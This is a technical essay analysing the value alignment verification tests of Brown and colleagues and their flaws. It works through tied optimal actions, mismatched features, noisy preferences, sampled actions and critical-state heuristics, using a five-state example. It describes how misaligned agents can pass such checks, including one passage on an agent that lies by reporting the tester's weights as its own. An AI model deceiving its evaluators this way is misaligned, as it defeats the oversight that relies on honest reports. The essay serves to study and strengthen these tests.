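Agents just inside the boundary pass, but they are safe only if they are perfectly rational. Each entry of Δw′ is how much the agent would lose, by its own reward, if it took the wrong action once and then followed π. For the weights (1, 1.05, 0), the entry at Start is 0.495. If that agent's planning is accurate only to within 0.5, it may take the detour, and the tester then loses 4.95. A cautious tester could require every entry to exceed a positive threshold, after fixing the scale of w′ so that an agent cannot pass just by doubling its weights.

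### Three ways to obtain the weights

The simplest way to get w′ is to ask the agent for it. *Value Alignment Verification* counts this as one query, however many features there are. The other two ways work out the weights from numbers about particular states.

An agent may be able to report its reward in a given state without knowing how that reward breaks down into features. Each answer gives a linear equation, R′(s) = w′·φ(s). If the reward has k features, the tester chooses k states with linearly independent feature vectors and solves the equations. Suppose two states have the features (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the agent reports rewards of 3 and 1. Then w′₁ + w′₂ = 3 and w′₁ − w′₂ = 1, so the weights are (2, 1). If the environment has fewer than k states with linearly independent feature vectors, fewer questions are enough. The tester may be unable to recover every weight, but the answers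 still determine the reward in every state and therefore every entry of Δw′.

An agent may instead know only its values, meaning how much reward it expects from a state or an action onwards. The definition of an action value then gives the reward:

R′(s) = Q′(s, a) − γ × (expected V′ of the next state).

Here Q′ and V′ are the agent's values when it behaves optimally under its own reward. The tester can use any action a without knowing whether the agent would take it. One question gives Q′(s, a), and one question about each possible next state gives the expected value of V′. If an action can lead to at most d_max states, recovering the reward in k states takes at most k(d_max + 1) questions.

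In the five-state environment, the bound is 3 × (1 + 1) = 6, but three questions are enough. An agent in X stays there, so the answer V′(X) = 5 gives both the current and next values in the equation, and the reward is 5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0.5. The same method works for G and Y.

For a grid with eight features where each move can end in one of three cells, the three approaches take 1, 8 and at most 32 questions. These counts are the same whether the grid has a hundred cells or a million. But the answer to the single question about weights contains eight numbers, so it gives the tester as much information as the answers to the eight questions about rewards. The approaches save questions but not computation, because the tester still has to solve for π and compute feature counts throughout the grid.

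The agent's answers must be accurate. An agent whose weights are (1, 1.14, 0) is misaligned, since 9 − 8.1 × 1.14 is negative. If it rounds its answers to one decimal place, it reports (1, 1.1, 0), and the tester computes 9 − 8.1 × 1.1 = 0.09 and passes the agent.

The agent's answers must also be truthful. *Value Alignment Verification* notes that a rational agent can answer any question about its policy or values, but it may not answer honestly. A misaligned agent that knows the tester's weights can report them as its own, or report the rewards and values they imply, and all three approaches would then wrongly pass it.

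### The proof, and what happens with ties

According to Lemma 1 in *Value Alignment Verification*, every reward in the aligned reward polytope belongs to the aligned reward set. The lemma is easiest to prove when the tester has exactly one optimal action in each state.

Suppose w′ passes the test. The product w′·μ_π(s, a) is what the agent would earn, by its own reward, from taking a once and then following the tester's policy π. So the agent earns less if it departs from π once to take an action that is not optimal for the tester. If the tester has only one optimal action in each state, this covers every one-step departure from π. A policy that no one-step departure can improve is optimal, so π is optimal for the agent. The values w′·μ_π(s, a) are then the agent's optimal action values. Every action that is wrong for the tester is strictly worse than the agent's best, so a rational agent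 never takes it.

The converse also holds in this case. If R′ is in the aligned reward set, π is the only policy that can be optimal under it. Every other action is then strictly worse for the agent, so every entry of Δw′ is positive. The test therefore passes a reward if and only if it is in the aligned reward set.

The step concluding that π is optimal for the agent fails when actions tie. Lemma 1 allows a state to have several optimal actions, but Δ has no row comparing them. The agent may strongly prefer one of these actions that π does not take, and Δ is computed as if the agent would follow π afterwards.

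The five-state environment is enough to show the failure. Let the tester's weights be (1, 0.5, 0.5), so that c and d are equally good at Fork, and let π take c. Fork then has no non-optimal action and contributes no row. The only remaining constraint comes from Start:

9w_G > 8.1w_X.

An agent with weights (1, 0.5, 10) passes, because 9 is greater than 4.05. But this agent would take d at Fork and go to Y. The route from Start through Fork to Y is worth 8.1 × 10 = 81 to it, while going to G is worth 9, so it takes the detour. The tester then gets 4.05 instead of 9, a loss of 4.95. The agent would pass even if its weight for Y were a million, because that weight does not appear in the constraint.

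One might hope to avoid this by choosing a different π. The notation in *Value Alignment Verification* suggests a policy that takes every optimal action with some probability. If π takes c and d half the time each, the constraint becomes

9w_G > 4.05w_X + 4.05w_Y.

This catches the agent above but passes one with weights (1, 0, 1.5), since 9 is greater than 6.075. That agent also goes to Y, because it gets 8.1 × 1.5 = 12.15 from the detour, and the tester again loses 4.95. The test fails because the averaged policy goes to X half the time, while the agent would always go to Y. Mixing X and Y in different proportions only changes which misaligned agents pass. The correct condition is that 9w_G exceeds 8.1 times the larger of w_X and w_Y, and no single policy gives that condition.

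### When ties are harmless

Some ties are harmless. If two routes across a grid pass through cells with the same features at each step, they have the same expected feature counts, so the agent must also be indifferent between them, whatever its weights are.

The lemma holds whenever the tester's tied optimal actions in each state all have the same feature counts under π. Every policy that uses only optimal actions then has the same counts as π, so it doesn't matter which of these policies the tester uses to build Δ or which the agent prefers.

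A harmful tie can occur only if two actions with different feature counts have exactly the same value for the tester. For each such pair, this happens only if the tester's weights lie on a particular plane through the origin. A finite environment has finitely many deterministic policies and so finitely many such planes, which together have zero volume. If the weights are drawn from a continuous distribution, the probability of a harmful tie is therefore zero.

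Experiments with weights drawn in this way would therefore not reveal the flaw, which may be why no correction seems to have appeared. Brown and colleagues list none on their project page. Panigrahi and Patnaik (2022), in *[Re] Value Alignment Verification*, rebuilt the tests from scratch and reported high accuracy with few errors of either kind. They mention no problem with ties in their abstract.

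People who set weights by hand are more likely to create harmful ties, because they use round numbers and give equal weights to outcomes they consider equally bad. In one of their test domains, Larian and colleagues use a weight of −1 for distance to the goal and −2 for being next to lava. If the distance is in steps, a cell next to lava has the same reward as an otherwise identical cell that is two steps further from the goal but not next to lava. Equal rewards in two cells make a tie between actions much more likely than random weights would, though they don't guarantee one.

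### Repairing the test

One repair is to build rows for every deterministic optimal policy of the tester and require all of them to be positive. In the example, this means taking c as the reference action and then d, which gives

9w_G > 8.1w_X and 9w_G > 8.1w_Y.

Both of the misaligned agents above now fail. The repair works in general because of a property of any agent that passes. Among the policies that use only tester-optimal actions, one earns the agent the most. Switching from that policy to another tester-optimal action cannot earn the agent more, since the policy is already the best of those. Switching to any other action earns it less, since the rows built from this policy are positive. So the policy is optimal for the agent among all policies, and every action that is wrong for the tester is strictly worse for the agent.

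The number of rows can grow exponentially. Suppose b leads to a series of ten rooms, each with two doors that are equally good for the tester but have different features behind them. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 routes through the rooms, and each gives its own row at Start. None of these rows is redundant, because an agent can like exactly the ten features on one route and dislike the rest. With thirty rooms, there are more than a billion rows.

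This repair can also make the test reject aligned agents. Suppose the tester's weights are (0.2, 1, 1), so the tester wants the agent to go through Fork and does not mind whether it ends in X or Y. An agent with weights (0.5, 1, 0) goes through Fork to X, since the detour is worth 8.1 to it and G is worth 4.5, so it is exactly aligned. But the row built from the policy that takes d requires 8.1w_Y > 9w_G, and the agent fails because its weight for Y is zero.

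No list of half-space constraints can fix this. The weights (0.5, 1, 0) and (0.5, 0, 1) are both aligned, but their average, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), is not. An agent with the average weights values the detour at 4.05 and G at 4.5, so it goes to G and leaves the tester 6.3 worse off. Any region defined by half-space constraints that contains the first two weight vectors also contains their average. So when there are harmful ties, the aligned reward set may not be a polytope.

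A repair with fewer constraints keeps a single deterministic π and requires the agent to value π's action in each state at least as highly as every other tester-optimal action there. This makes π optimal for the agent, which supplies the missing step of the proof. The repair needs at most one constraint for each state and alternative action, but it fails aligned agents that prefer a different tester-optimal action. The following results are for the tester with weights (1, 0.5, 0.5).

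| Agent's weights | Exactly aligned | π takes c | π takes c and d equally | All optimal policies | π takes c, with tied actions added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5, 10) | no | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| (1, 0, 1.5) | no | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| (1, 0.5, 0.6) | yes | pass | pass | pass | fail |

A tester who has the agent's reward weights w′ can avoid both kinds of error by solving the environment again with w′ as the reward. This gives every action that is optimal for the agent in each state, including ties, and the agent passes if all these actions are also optimal for the tester. The tester can compare actions without listing policies because, as Batra notes, an action is optimal exactly when some optimal deterministic policy takes it. Such a policy can take that action in its own state and any optimal action in every other state.

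Planning with the agent's weights requires solving one planning problem per agent, whereas the tester can compute Δ once and use it for any number of agents. The tester can also turn half-spaces into preference questions for agents that cannot state their weights. If the tester has no harmful ties, the original test is exact and much faster. Otherwise, planning with the agent's weights is safer when they are available.

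### Shared features and a shared environment

All these versions of the test assume that the agent's reward is linear in the tester's features. *Value Alignment Verification* repeats the defence that the features can be nonlinear, and adds that a program could learn them from raw observations without supervision. This is a good answer to the worry that linear rewards are too simple, but it does not show that the tester and the agent have the same features, which is a separate assumption that is harder to justify.

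In the five-state environment, the tester's features cover only G, X and Y. Suppose an agent has the tester's weights for these but also receives a reward of 6 for being in Fork. The agent values going through Fork to X at 0.9 × (6 + 4.5) = 9.45, more than the 9 it gets from G, so it takes the detour. This reduces the tester's return by 4.95. If the tester asks for the weights of G, X and Y, the agent can truthfully answer (1, 0.5, 0.2) and pass.

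Asking for the rewards in G, X and Y gives the same false pass. A fourth question, about Fork, would reveal the problem, because the tester's features predict a reward of zero there and the agent would report 6. With k features, k questions are just enough to calculate the weights, so none are left to check whether the linear model fits. A tester who doubts that it fits should ask about more states than the bound requires.

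Giving every state its own feature removes the problem for rewards on states. The row for Start then includes −0.9 times the reward in Fork, and the agent fails with 9 − 5.4 − 4.05 = −0.45. But there are now as many features as states, so the tester may have to ask about almost the whole environment. The test is short only when a few features describe everything the agent cares about, and the tester needs to know that beforehand.

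State features cannot represent a reward that depends on the action, even with one feature for every state. An agent might have the tester's weights but also a penalty of 5 for taking action a at Start. It then values that action at 4 and the detour at 4.05, so it goes to X, although its rewards in all five states match the tester's. Larian and colleagues use features of state-action pairs, which can describe this agent, but they still assume that all their environments share one known list of features.

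The assumption can also exclude aligned agents. Skalse and colleagues discuss potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where Φ is any function of the state. Shaping never changes which policies are optimal. With Φ equal to 10 at Fork and zero elsewhere, an agent with the tester's weights gains 9 when it enters Fork from Start and loses 10 when it leaves. The detour is still worth 9 + 0.9 × (−10 + 4.5) = 4.05, so the agent behaves as the tester wants. But its reward depends on its move as well as its state, so no weights on features of states can describe that reward.

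Panigrahi and Patnaik also tried gridworlds whose reward was a nonlinear function of the features, and included these in their report of high accuracy. This is encouraging for rewards that are moderately nonlinear, but it doesn't guarantee high accuracy on them.

The tester also has to know the environment's transition probabilities, because the feature counts depend on them. Suppose action a at Start actually fails a tenth of the time and leaves the agent where it was. Always trying a is then worth about 8.90 to the tester instead of 9. An agent with weights (1, 1.105, 0) values the detour at 8.95. It passes the original test, which compares 8.95 with 9, but in the real environment it prefers the detour, and the tester gets about 4.85 less than from always trying a.

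Some errors in the transition probabilities are harmless. Batra gives an example with two states, 0 and 1, and two actions, a and b. In one version, action b leads to state 1 with probability 0.6 from state 0 and 0.5 from state 1, and action a with probability 0.2 and 0.3. In the other version, the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5 for b, and 0.4 and 0.2 for a. In both versions, it is optimal to always take b if state 1 has the higher reward, and to always take a if state 0 does. A tester using the wrong version would therefore still judge every agent correctly, provided the agent's reward depends only on the state. Batra proves that two sets of transition probabilities are interchangeable in this way exactly when each deterministic policy is optimal for the same state rewards under both.

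## An exact test from preferences between trajectories

An agent that cannot report its reward weights may still be able to report which of two trajectories (sequences of states and actions) it prefers. *Value Alignment Verification* shows how to use these preferences instead of the weights in an exact test. The agent must still be rational, and its reward must be linear in the tester's features. It must also act on the same reward that it uses to compare trajectories.

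### What one answer reveals

Let Φ(ξ) be the discounted sum of features along a trajectory ξ. An agent with weights w′ values the trajectory at w′·Φ(ξ), so it prefers A to B exactly when

w′·(Φ(A) − Φ(B)) > 0.

In the five-state environment, the tester might ask whether the agent would rather go from Start to G or from Start through Fork to X, staying at the destination in both cases. The feature sums are (9, 0, 0) and (0, 8.1, 0), so choosing G gives the half-space constraint 9w_G > 8.1w_X, which is also the first row of the matrix test. When actions have deterministic outcomes, every row of that test compares two trajectories from the same state. One starts with an optimal action and the other with a wrong action, and both then follow the tester's policy π. The second row compares going from Fork to X with going from Fork to Y, so the tester can ask two questions instead of asking for the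 weights.

When outcomes are random, each row is a difference between averages. The tester then has to ask about gambles ("action a and then π, or action b and then π?"), because a bad action can turn out better than a good one by luck.

A tester can also use comparisons that match no row. Let C(T) be the set of all weights that answer every question in a test T as the tester would. The test has no false positives if

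C(T) ⊆ ARS(R),

where ARS(R) is the aligned reward set. To avoid false negatives as well, the tester needs the opposite inclusion, so that every aligned reward gives the right answers. If the questions come from the rows of the matrix test, both inclusions hold unless the tester has a harmful tie of the kind described in the previous section.

The inequalities are strict, so the agent must be allowed to answer "no preference", and the tester must count that answer as a failure. If the agent has to pick one of the two trajectories, an indifferent agent can pass by luck, as it can when the tester asks for actions. Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024) model such a forced answer as a fair coin flip in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*.

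### Two questions on an island

*Value Alignment Verification* illustrates the method with a gridworld called island navigation. The tester's reward is 50 for the goal, −1 for an ordinary cell and −50 for water. Two preference questions are enough to verify any rational agent that shares these three features. One checks that the agent prefers reaching the goal to visiting more ordinary cells, and the other checks that it prefers ordinary cells to water.

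The first check is stricter than it sounds. Suppose that the discount factor is 0.9, that the episode ends at the goal, and that the agent is one step away from it. Entering now is worth w_goal, counted from the next step, while spending one more step on an ordinary cell first is worth w_cell + 0.9w_goal. The agent prefers to enter now if

0.1w_goal > w_cell.

Comparing the goal with staying on ordinary cells forever gives the same condition, since staying forever is worth 10w_cell. An agent that gets 50 for the goal and 6 for an ordinary cell values the goal more than any single ordinary cell, but it would never enter the goal, because wandering forever is worth 60 to it. The question must therefore be about whole trajectories, not just two kinds of cell.

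For the second check, the tester can offer two routes of equal length, one of which goes through water. An agent that answers both questions correctly prefers to reach the goal without delay and to avoid water. If going through water is never shorter, these two preferences determine every choice the agent makes on land.

The two questions above are not enough when there is a shortcut through water. Suppose the agent can reach the goal in two steps through one water cell, or in four steps over three ordinary cells. An agent with rewards of 50, −1 and −2 for the goal, ordinary cells and water answers both questions correctly. But it values the wet route at 38.7 and the dry route at 30.4, so it goes through the water. By the tester's reward, the wet route is worth −4.5, which is 34.9 less than the dry route. With these rewards for the goal and ordinary cells, the agent stays dry only if its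 penalty for water is larger than about 11.3. A question that compares the two routes reveals the misalignment, and the matrix test produces that question automatically because its rows come from the environment's actual routes.

*Value Alignment Verification* also applies the method to a gridworld with lava. The calculation is the same for any hazard, but the layout and the size of the penalty determine which trade-offs the questions must include.

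### Whether a few random questions are enough

Computing the right questions requires solving the environment and finding the necessary half-spaces. It would be simpler to generate random pairs of trajectories and ask the agent which trajectory it prefers in each pair. *Value Alignment Verification* suggests that a logarithmic number of these preferences is enough to represent the aligned reward set accurately. The claim relies on a theorem from *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019), which is about learning a reward from ranked behaviour and measures progress by the volume of reward weights still possible.

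Their argument starts with a large number J₀ of wrong weight vectors. A plane through the origin cuts the space of weights in half, so the first random comparison removes about J₀/2 of them. They assume that the wrong vectors are spread evenly over the available comparisons, so that each later comparison again removes half of what is left. After k comparisons,

J_k = J₀/2ᵏ.

Removing 99% of the wrong weights would then take log₂(100) = 6.6 comparisons, or seven in practice.

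The assumption of an even spread fails for weights close to the true ones. If the planes have uniformly random directions, a comparison rules out a weight vector at an angle θ from the true one with probability θ/180°. This probability is 50% for a vector at 90° and only 5% for one at 9°. Vectors far from the true one therefore tend to be ruled out first, and each later comparison removes a smaller share of those that remain. For two and three features, the expected share of directions left can be worked out exactly.

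| | Halving argument | Two features | Three features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left after 7 questions | 0.8% | 12.5% | 6.3% |
| Questions needed to leave 1% | 7 | 99 | 21 |

With two features, the share left after k questions is 1/(k + 1). With d features, it eventually falls in proportion to 1/kᵈ⁻¹. The approximation that each question halves the share is better when there are many features, because most wrong weight vectors are then nearly perpendicular to the true one. Even then, it holds only for the early questions.

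A logarithm does appear in a related problem if someone chooses the questions well. *Average-case Complexity of Teaching Convex Polytopes via Halfspace Queries* (Kumar, Singla and colleagues, 2020) studies how to find which region contains a target when n planes cut a d-dimensional space into regions. A learner that asks about random planes needs a number of questions proportional to n. It needs fewer if it goes through the planes in random order and skips every question whose answer already follows from the earlier ones. After k planes, the chance that it has to ask the next question is at most proportional to d/k, and adding up these chances gives about d log n questions on average.

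A teacher that knows the target needs only about d questions on average, because it has to ask only about the planes that border the target's region. For example, a hundred lines in a plane, with no two parallel and no three meeting at a point, create 5,051 regions, and the formulas of Kumar and colleagues give an average of 3.96 sides per region. A tester is in the teacher's position, since the aligned reward polytope is the region where every row of the matrix test is positive. But a particular tester may need many more questions than the average, because in the worst case its region borders all n planes and it has to ask about every one.

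### Small volume does not imply alignment

The sufficient condition depends on where the remaining weights lie, so it may not hold even if random questions did shrink the volume as fast as the halving argument predicts. For example, in the five-state environment, the tester asks whether the agent would rather spend one step in G or six steps in Y, and then one step in G or seven steps in Y. With the tester's weights (1, 0.5, 0.2), six steps in Y are worth 0.94 and seven are worth 1.04, so the right answers are G and then Y. These answers confine w_Y to between 0.192 and 0.213 times w_G.

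Only 0.3% of all directions satisfy both constraints, but about 73% of those are misaligned. Neither question involves X, so an agent with weights (1, 5, 0.2) passes and then takes the detour through Fork to X. The two questions from the matrix test leave about 17% of all directions, and all of them are aligned.

Random questions would eventually stop missing X. If they cover all directions, the remaining region eventually shrinks around the tester's weights, which lie strictly inside the aligned set if the tester has no harmful ties. How long this takes depends on how close the weights are to the set's boundary. For the weights (1, 0.5, 0.2), the nearest boundary is the plane w_X = w_Y, at an angle of 10.8°. A random question has a 6% chance of catching a misaligned agent just beyond the nearest point of that plane, so the tester needs 49 random questions for a 95% chance of catching this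 one agent. The second question of the matrix test catches it every time. Brown, Goo and Niekum call sampling random half-space constraints infeasible in practice, and their theorem does not address containment in the aligned set.

Random questions support a weaker conclusion. If an agent would answer more than 1% of questions from some distribution wrongly, its chance of getting 299 random ones all right is below 5%. A pass is good evidence that the agent would answer most further questions from that distribution correctly. Ge and colleagues prove a similar result for learners: without noise, the number of random comparisons needed to predict further answers grows in proportion to the number of features. They also prove that these comparisons may not determine the weights, however accurate the predictions are, whereas a learner who chooses the comparisons can recover the weights efficiently.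 This distinction matters for testing because most random trajectories are poor, so an agent can rank them almost perfectly and still get the few comparisons that involve its best options wrong.

### Questions that fail aligned agents

Comparisons between poor trajectories can also make a test too strict. In the five-state environment, an agent with weights (1, 0.5, 0.49) is exactly aligned. It prefers G to the detour, by 9 to 4.05, and at Fork it prefers X to Y, by 4.5 to 4.41. Suppose the tester asks it to compare the trajectory from Start through Fork to X with the one from Fork to Y.

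| | Start, Fork, X | Fork, Y |
|---|---|---|
| Tester, weights (1, 0.5, 0.2) | 4.05 | 1.8 |
| Agent, weights (1, 0.5, 0.49) | 4.05 | 4.41 |

The agent gives the wrong answer and fails the test. The tester's answer requires 8.1w_X > 9w_Y, or w_X > 1.11w_Y, but good behaviour in this environment requires only w_X > w_Y. The agent never faces the choice in the question, because the two trajectories begin in different states.

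Starting both trajectories in the same state does not always help. If a room had three doors, leading directly to G, X and Y, an agent that ranked them G, Y, X would always choose G, as the tester wants. It would still fail a question comparing X with Y.

Asking many such questions can exclude most aligned agents. The five-state environment has five trajectories that begin at Start or Fork and continue forever. Ranking all of them as the tester does requires

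w_G > w_X > 1.11w_Y > 0.

If each weight is drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, 17.5% of weight vectors satisfy the two constraints for alignment, but only 1.9% satisfy those from the full ranking. The full ranking rejects 89% of aligned weights. Some of its constraints are irrelevant to choosing well. For example, preferring to go from Fork to X rather than from Start through Fork to X only shows that the agent likes X enough to want it sooner. An agent with weights (1, −0.1, −0.5) is exactly aligned, even though it would rather reach X later.

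The tester can avoid these false negatives when each action has only one possible outcome and the tester has one optimal action in each state. The tester compares the optimal trajectory from a state only with trajectories that diverge from that trajectory at some point, and lets both continue forever. Every aligned agent has the same optimal actions as the tester, so it strictly prefers the optimal trajectory. The questions from the matrix test all have this form.

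People who teach rewards value the stricter questions for the information they provide. Brown, Goo and Niekum prove that a full ranking of policies never leaves more possible rewards than knowing the best policy does. Larian and colleagues find that unlimited comparisons constrain a reward more tightly than unlimited demonstrations do. The extra constraints can matter if the environment changes. If a new environment offered a choice between Y in one step and X in two, the agent with weights (1, 0.5, 0.49) would choose Y, and the tester would lose 2.25. But a tester who only needs to verify behaviour in the original environment has no reason to fail that agent.

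### Noisy and inconsistent answers

The guarantee assumes that the agent always gives the answer its reward implies. A common model of noisy answers, the Bradley–Terry model, makes mistakes more likely when the options are close in value:

probability of choosing A = 1/(1 + exp(−β × (value of A − value of B))).

The parameter β measures how reliable the agent is. As Larian and colleagues note, an answer becomes an exact half-space constraint only as β goes to infinity.

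With β = 1, an agent with the tester's own weights answers the Start question correctly 99.3% of the time and the Fork question 93.7% of the time. It passes both 93% of the time, so the test now has a false negative rate of 7%. An agent with weights (1, 0.5, 0.51), which would go to Y, passes 47% of the time. The rates also depend on the scale of the reward. An agent with a tenth of the tester's weights behaves identically, but at the same β it passes only 35% of the time.

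The tester can repeat each question and take the majority answer. A few repetitions are enough for the aligned agent with the tester's weights. But the agent with weights (1, 0.5, 0.51) gives the right answer at Fork 47.8% of the time, and the tester needs about 1,300 repetitions to reduce the chance that most of its answers are right to 5%. The number of repetitions needed grows without limit for agents closer to the boundary, so under this kind of noise, no fixed number can verify exact alignment for every possible agent. A tester can still catch agents whose preference for the wrong option exceeds a chosen margin.

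Ge and colleagues prove a similar limit for learning. Under the usual noise models, no learner can efficiently predict a person's true preferences for every distribution of questions, because the questions might all concern near ties. Learning becomes efficient if near ties are rare enough or if the learner can choose what to ask. A tester can also choose its questions, but it must keep the ones that separate aligned from misaligned agents, and some misaligned agents will be nearly indifferent on those.

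Repetition also relies on the agent's mistakes being independent. A deterministic agent that answers a query wrongly will give the same wrong answer however many times the tester repeats it. Reversing the order of the options would at least reveal an agent that always picks the first.

Inconsistent answers can show that the agent is not rational or does not share the tester's features. If an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the three difference vectors add to zero, so no weights can make all three comparisons positive. The shortest test may not reveal such an agent. In the five-state environment, every combination of answers to the two questions fits some weights, so an agent with no stable reward can pass without contradicting itself.

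Here the tester can use the constraints it removed as redundant to check whether the agent's answers are consistent. Any rational agent that passes both questions must also prefer going from Start to G over going from Start through Fork to Y. This constraint is redundant for the same reason as Hall's in the SCOT example. If the tester asks about it as a third question, a rational agent that answers without noise cannot wrongly fail. But an agent that chooses Y has contradicted its earlier answers, and the tester can no longer rely on the proof that a pass means alignment.

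## Testing a black-box policy by asking for actions

Many trained policies cannot output reward weights or compare trajectories. For example, a neural network that drives a car turns camera images into steering commands, so a tester can only present a situation and record the command. The tester still has an explicit reward, so it is easy to define a right answer as any action that is optimal under that reward.

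An exactly aligned agent takes only actions that are optimal under the human's reward, so it passes whichever states the tester asks about. An aligned agent can fail preference questions, though, because it may rank two poor trajectories differently from the tester. The difficulty with asking for actions is false positives, where a misaligned agent also passes.

### What sampled actions cannot prove

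*Value Alignment Verification* proves that no finite number of sampled actions can verify exact alignment, because an agent may act partly at random. In the five-state environment, an agent that picks its actions uniformly at random has a 1/4 chance of passing a test with one question at Start and one at Fork. Asking each question ten times reduces this chance to about one in a million, but other agents are much harder to detect.

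Suppose the tester asks n questions, and in every state where a wrong action exists, the agent takes one with probability p > 0. The agent is misaligned however small p is, because each possible error lowers its expected return. It passes with probability at least (1 − p)ⁿ, which approaches 1 as p shrinks. So for any n, some misaligned agents are almost certain to pass.

| Agent's error rate | Questions needed for a 95% chance of catching it |
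|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The tester can spread these questions over many states if the agent errs at the same rate everywhere, but has to ask all of them in a single state if the agent errs only there. In the environment with a hundred extra forks, 102 states offer a real choice. If the agent errs 1% of the time in one of those states and the tester doesn't know which, catching it takes about 30,500 questions.

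Assuming the agent is rational does not help. An agent with weights (1, 0, 0) has no preference between X and Y, so it can take d at Fork once in every hundred visits and still be rational.

A tester might settle for epsilon-alignment, since rare errors often reduce the reward only slightly. An agent that errs 1% of the time at both Start and Fork falls short by at most 0.0497, which is acceptable if ε is 0.05. But a test that requires 299 right answers at Start fails this agent 95% of the time, and under epsilon-alignment each of those failures is a false negative. The tester therefore has to allow some wrong answers, which makes it hard to separate agents just inside the limit from those just outside it. Telling an error rate of 1% from one of 2%, with a 5% chance of a mistake either way, takes about 1,600 answers in a single state. Separating 1% from 1.1% would take far more.

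### Reading the action probabilities

The impossibility result does not apply if the agent reports the probability of every action. One report per state then shows whether the agent ever takes a wrong action there. If it takes no wrong action in any state, it is exactly aligned. The tester can also calculate how far a misaligned agent falls short. The probabilities and the environment give a set of linear equations for the agent's value in every state, and the tester solves them and compares these values with the best possible ones. This method works for every policy, rational or not, and for any ε. It requires one question for each state that offers a real choice.

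Many neural networks can supply these probabilities because they score each action and convert the scores with the softmax function, which makes an action's probability proportional to the exponential of its score. Softmax never gives an action a probability of exactly zero. With two actions, the wrong one still has a 1% chance when its score is 4.6 lower than the other's. A network that samples its actions from these probabilities can therefore never be exactly aligned in an environment with wrong actions. The same network may be exactly aligned if it always takes the highest-scoring action, so the tester has to know how the agent will choose actions in use.

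Reading action probabilities in only a few states does not solve the problem of ties. An agent that is indifferent between the exits but always turns left assigns a probability of 100% to the left exit, as does an agent that strongly prefers that exit.

### The shortest list of states

In a large environment, the tester wants to ask about as few states as possible. The direct way to find the shortest test is to check sets of states, from smallest to largest, until one is found for which no misaligned agent could answer every question correctly. *Value Alignment Verification* considers a search over subsets of states and rejects it as intractable.

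Choosing which states to test is hard partly because there are so many possible sets. A 9 by 9 grid has 81 cells, which gives about 27 million sets of up to five cells and 1.9 trillion sets of exactly ten. Checking even one set is difficult, because an agent's action in one state depends on what it plans to do in later states, so a right answer does not give a single half-space constraint on the agent's weights. An exhaustive check would take every deterministic policy that gives the right answers in the set and at least one wrong answer outside it, and use linear programming to test whether any weights make that policy optimal. This is infeasible on a 9 by 9 grid with four actions, which has about 6 × 10⁴⁸ deterministic policies.

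For rational agents in general, the search would not even shorten the test. An agent with zero reward everywhere can take the right action in every state on the list and a wrong one in some other state. To rule out false positives, the list must therefore include every state where some action is wrong, and even then the test works only for agents that do not act at random.

A shorter list of questions requires a further assumption, for example that the agent has a strict preference wherever the tester does. In the environment with a hundred extra forks, this assumption reduces the number of necessary questions from 102 to two, one at Start and one at any fork. It is more plausible for agents with randomly drawn weights than for agents whose designer left some features without a reward.

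*Value Alignment Verification* proposes three heuristics for choosing the states. None of them comes with a proof that a pass means exact alignment.

### Critical states

In most situations on an empty highway, it matters little whether a car speeds up slightly or drifts a little to the left. It matters a great deal if the car in front brakes hard. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, call a situation of the second kind a critical state and give two ways to compute which states are critical. One looks for states where the policy's choice of action has low entropy, meaning that the policy concentrates on a few actions. The other compares the best action value with the average over all actions:

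max over a of Q(s, a) − average over a of Q(s, a) > t,

where t is a threshold that the user chooses. The left-hand side is how much an agent loses on average by taking one random action in the state.

The critical-state test uses the second definition with the tester's own action values. The tester solves the environment for these values, calculates the gap in each state, and asks for the agent's action wherever the gap exceeds t. This requires solving only one planning problem and going through the states once. The test needs no features, so the reward does not have to be linear.

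In the five-state environment, the best action at Start is worth 9 and the average is 6.525, a gap of 2.475. At Fork, the values are 4.5 and 3.15, a gap of 1.35. With a threshold of 2, the tester asks only about Start. An agent with weights (1, 0.2, 0.5) takes action a there and passes, but it would go to Y at Fork, which loses the tester 2.7. With a threshold of 1, the tester asks about both states and catches this agent. With a threshold of 2.5, the tester asks no questions and every agent passes.

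Like ε, the threshold is measured in the units of the tester's reward. If the tester doubles all the weights, a threshold of 2 also includes Fork.

The threshold does allow a modest guarantee for agents that never act at random. The gap is the average loss over all actions, so in a state that the tester skips, no single action can lose more than t times the number of actions, |A|. An agent that passes makes no mistakes in critical states, and even if it errs at every other step, its total shortfall is at most

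|A| × t/(1 − γ).

This bound holds whether or not the agent is rational, unlike the guarantees for the exact tests. But it is loose. For the example with a threshold of 2, it gives 40, while the largest shortfall a passing agent can have is 2.7. To guarantee a shortfall of at most 0.5 with four actions and a discount factor of 0.9, the tester would need a threshold of 0.0125 and would probably ask about most of the environment. With a threshold of zero, the test covers every state with a wrong action.

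Averaging over actions also understates disasters that only a few actions cause. Suppose one of the four moves in a cell goes over a cliff and is 10 worse than the other three, which are equally good. The gap is 10/4 = 2.5. In another cell, three of the four moves are each 4 worse than the best, so the gap is 3. A tester with a threshold of 2.75 would ask about the second cell and skip the one with the cliff. Comparing the best action with the worst would rank the cliff cell first and remove the factor |A| from the bound.

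### Whose critical states

Huang and colleagues instead use critical states to help a user decide whether to use an agent and when to take over from it. They compute these states from the agent's policy or its own action values, and show the user what the agent does in them. A self-driving car that does not treat a red light as critical has probably failed to learn something basic, even if it has stopped at every red light so far.

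The agent's own list of critical states can reveal a difference in preferences that the tester's version cannot. The agent with weights (1, 0, 0) is indifferent at Fork but always happens to take c, so it gives the right answer if the tester asks for its action there. By the agent's own values, though, the gap at Fork is zero, so Fork would be missing from its list at any threshold. A tester who considers Fork critical could see from this omission that the agent doesn't share the preference for X. The tester would need the agent's action values for this, which many trained policies can supply even if they have no readable reward.

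But people may not notice such omissions. Huang and colleagues recruited 72 participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk for a study with the video game Pong, in which a player moves a paddle to hit a ball. One group learned only that the policy wins 95% of its games. Each of the other five groups saw a set of critical states, with at most one planted error. Participants who saw the policy take a wrong action trusted it significantly less than those who saw a correct set. A missing or unnecessary critical state made no significant difference to participants' ratings. Almost half of the participants who saw a correct set still chose to take control in a critical state that they had seen the policy handle.

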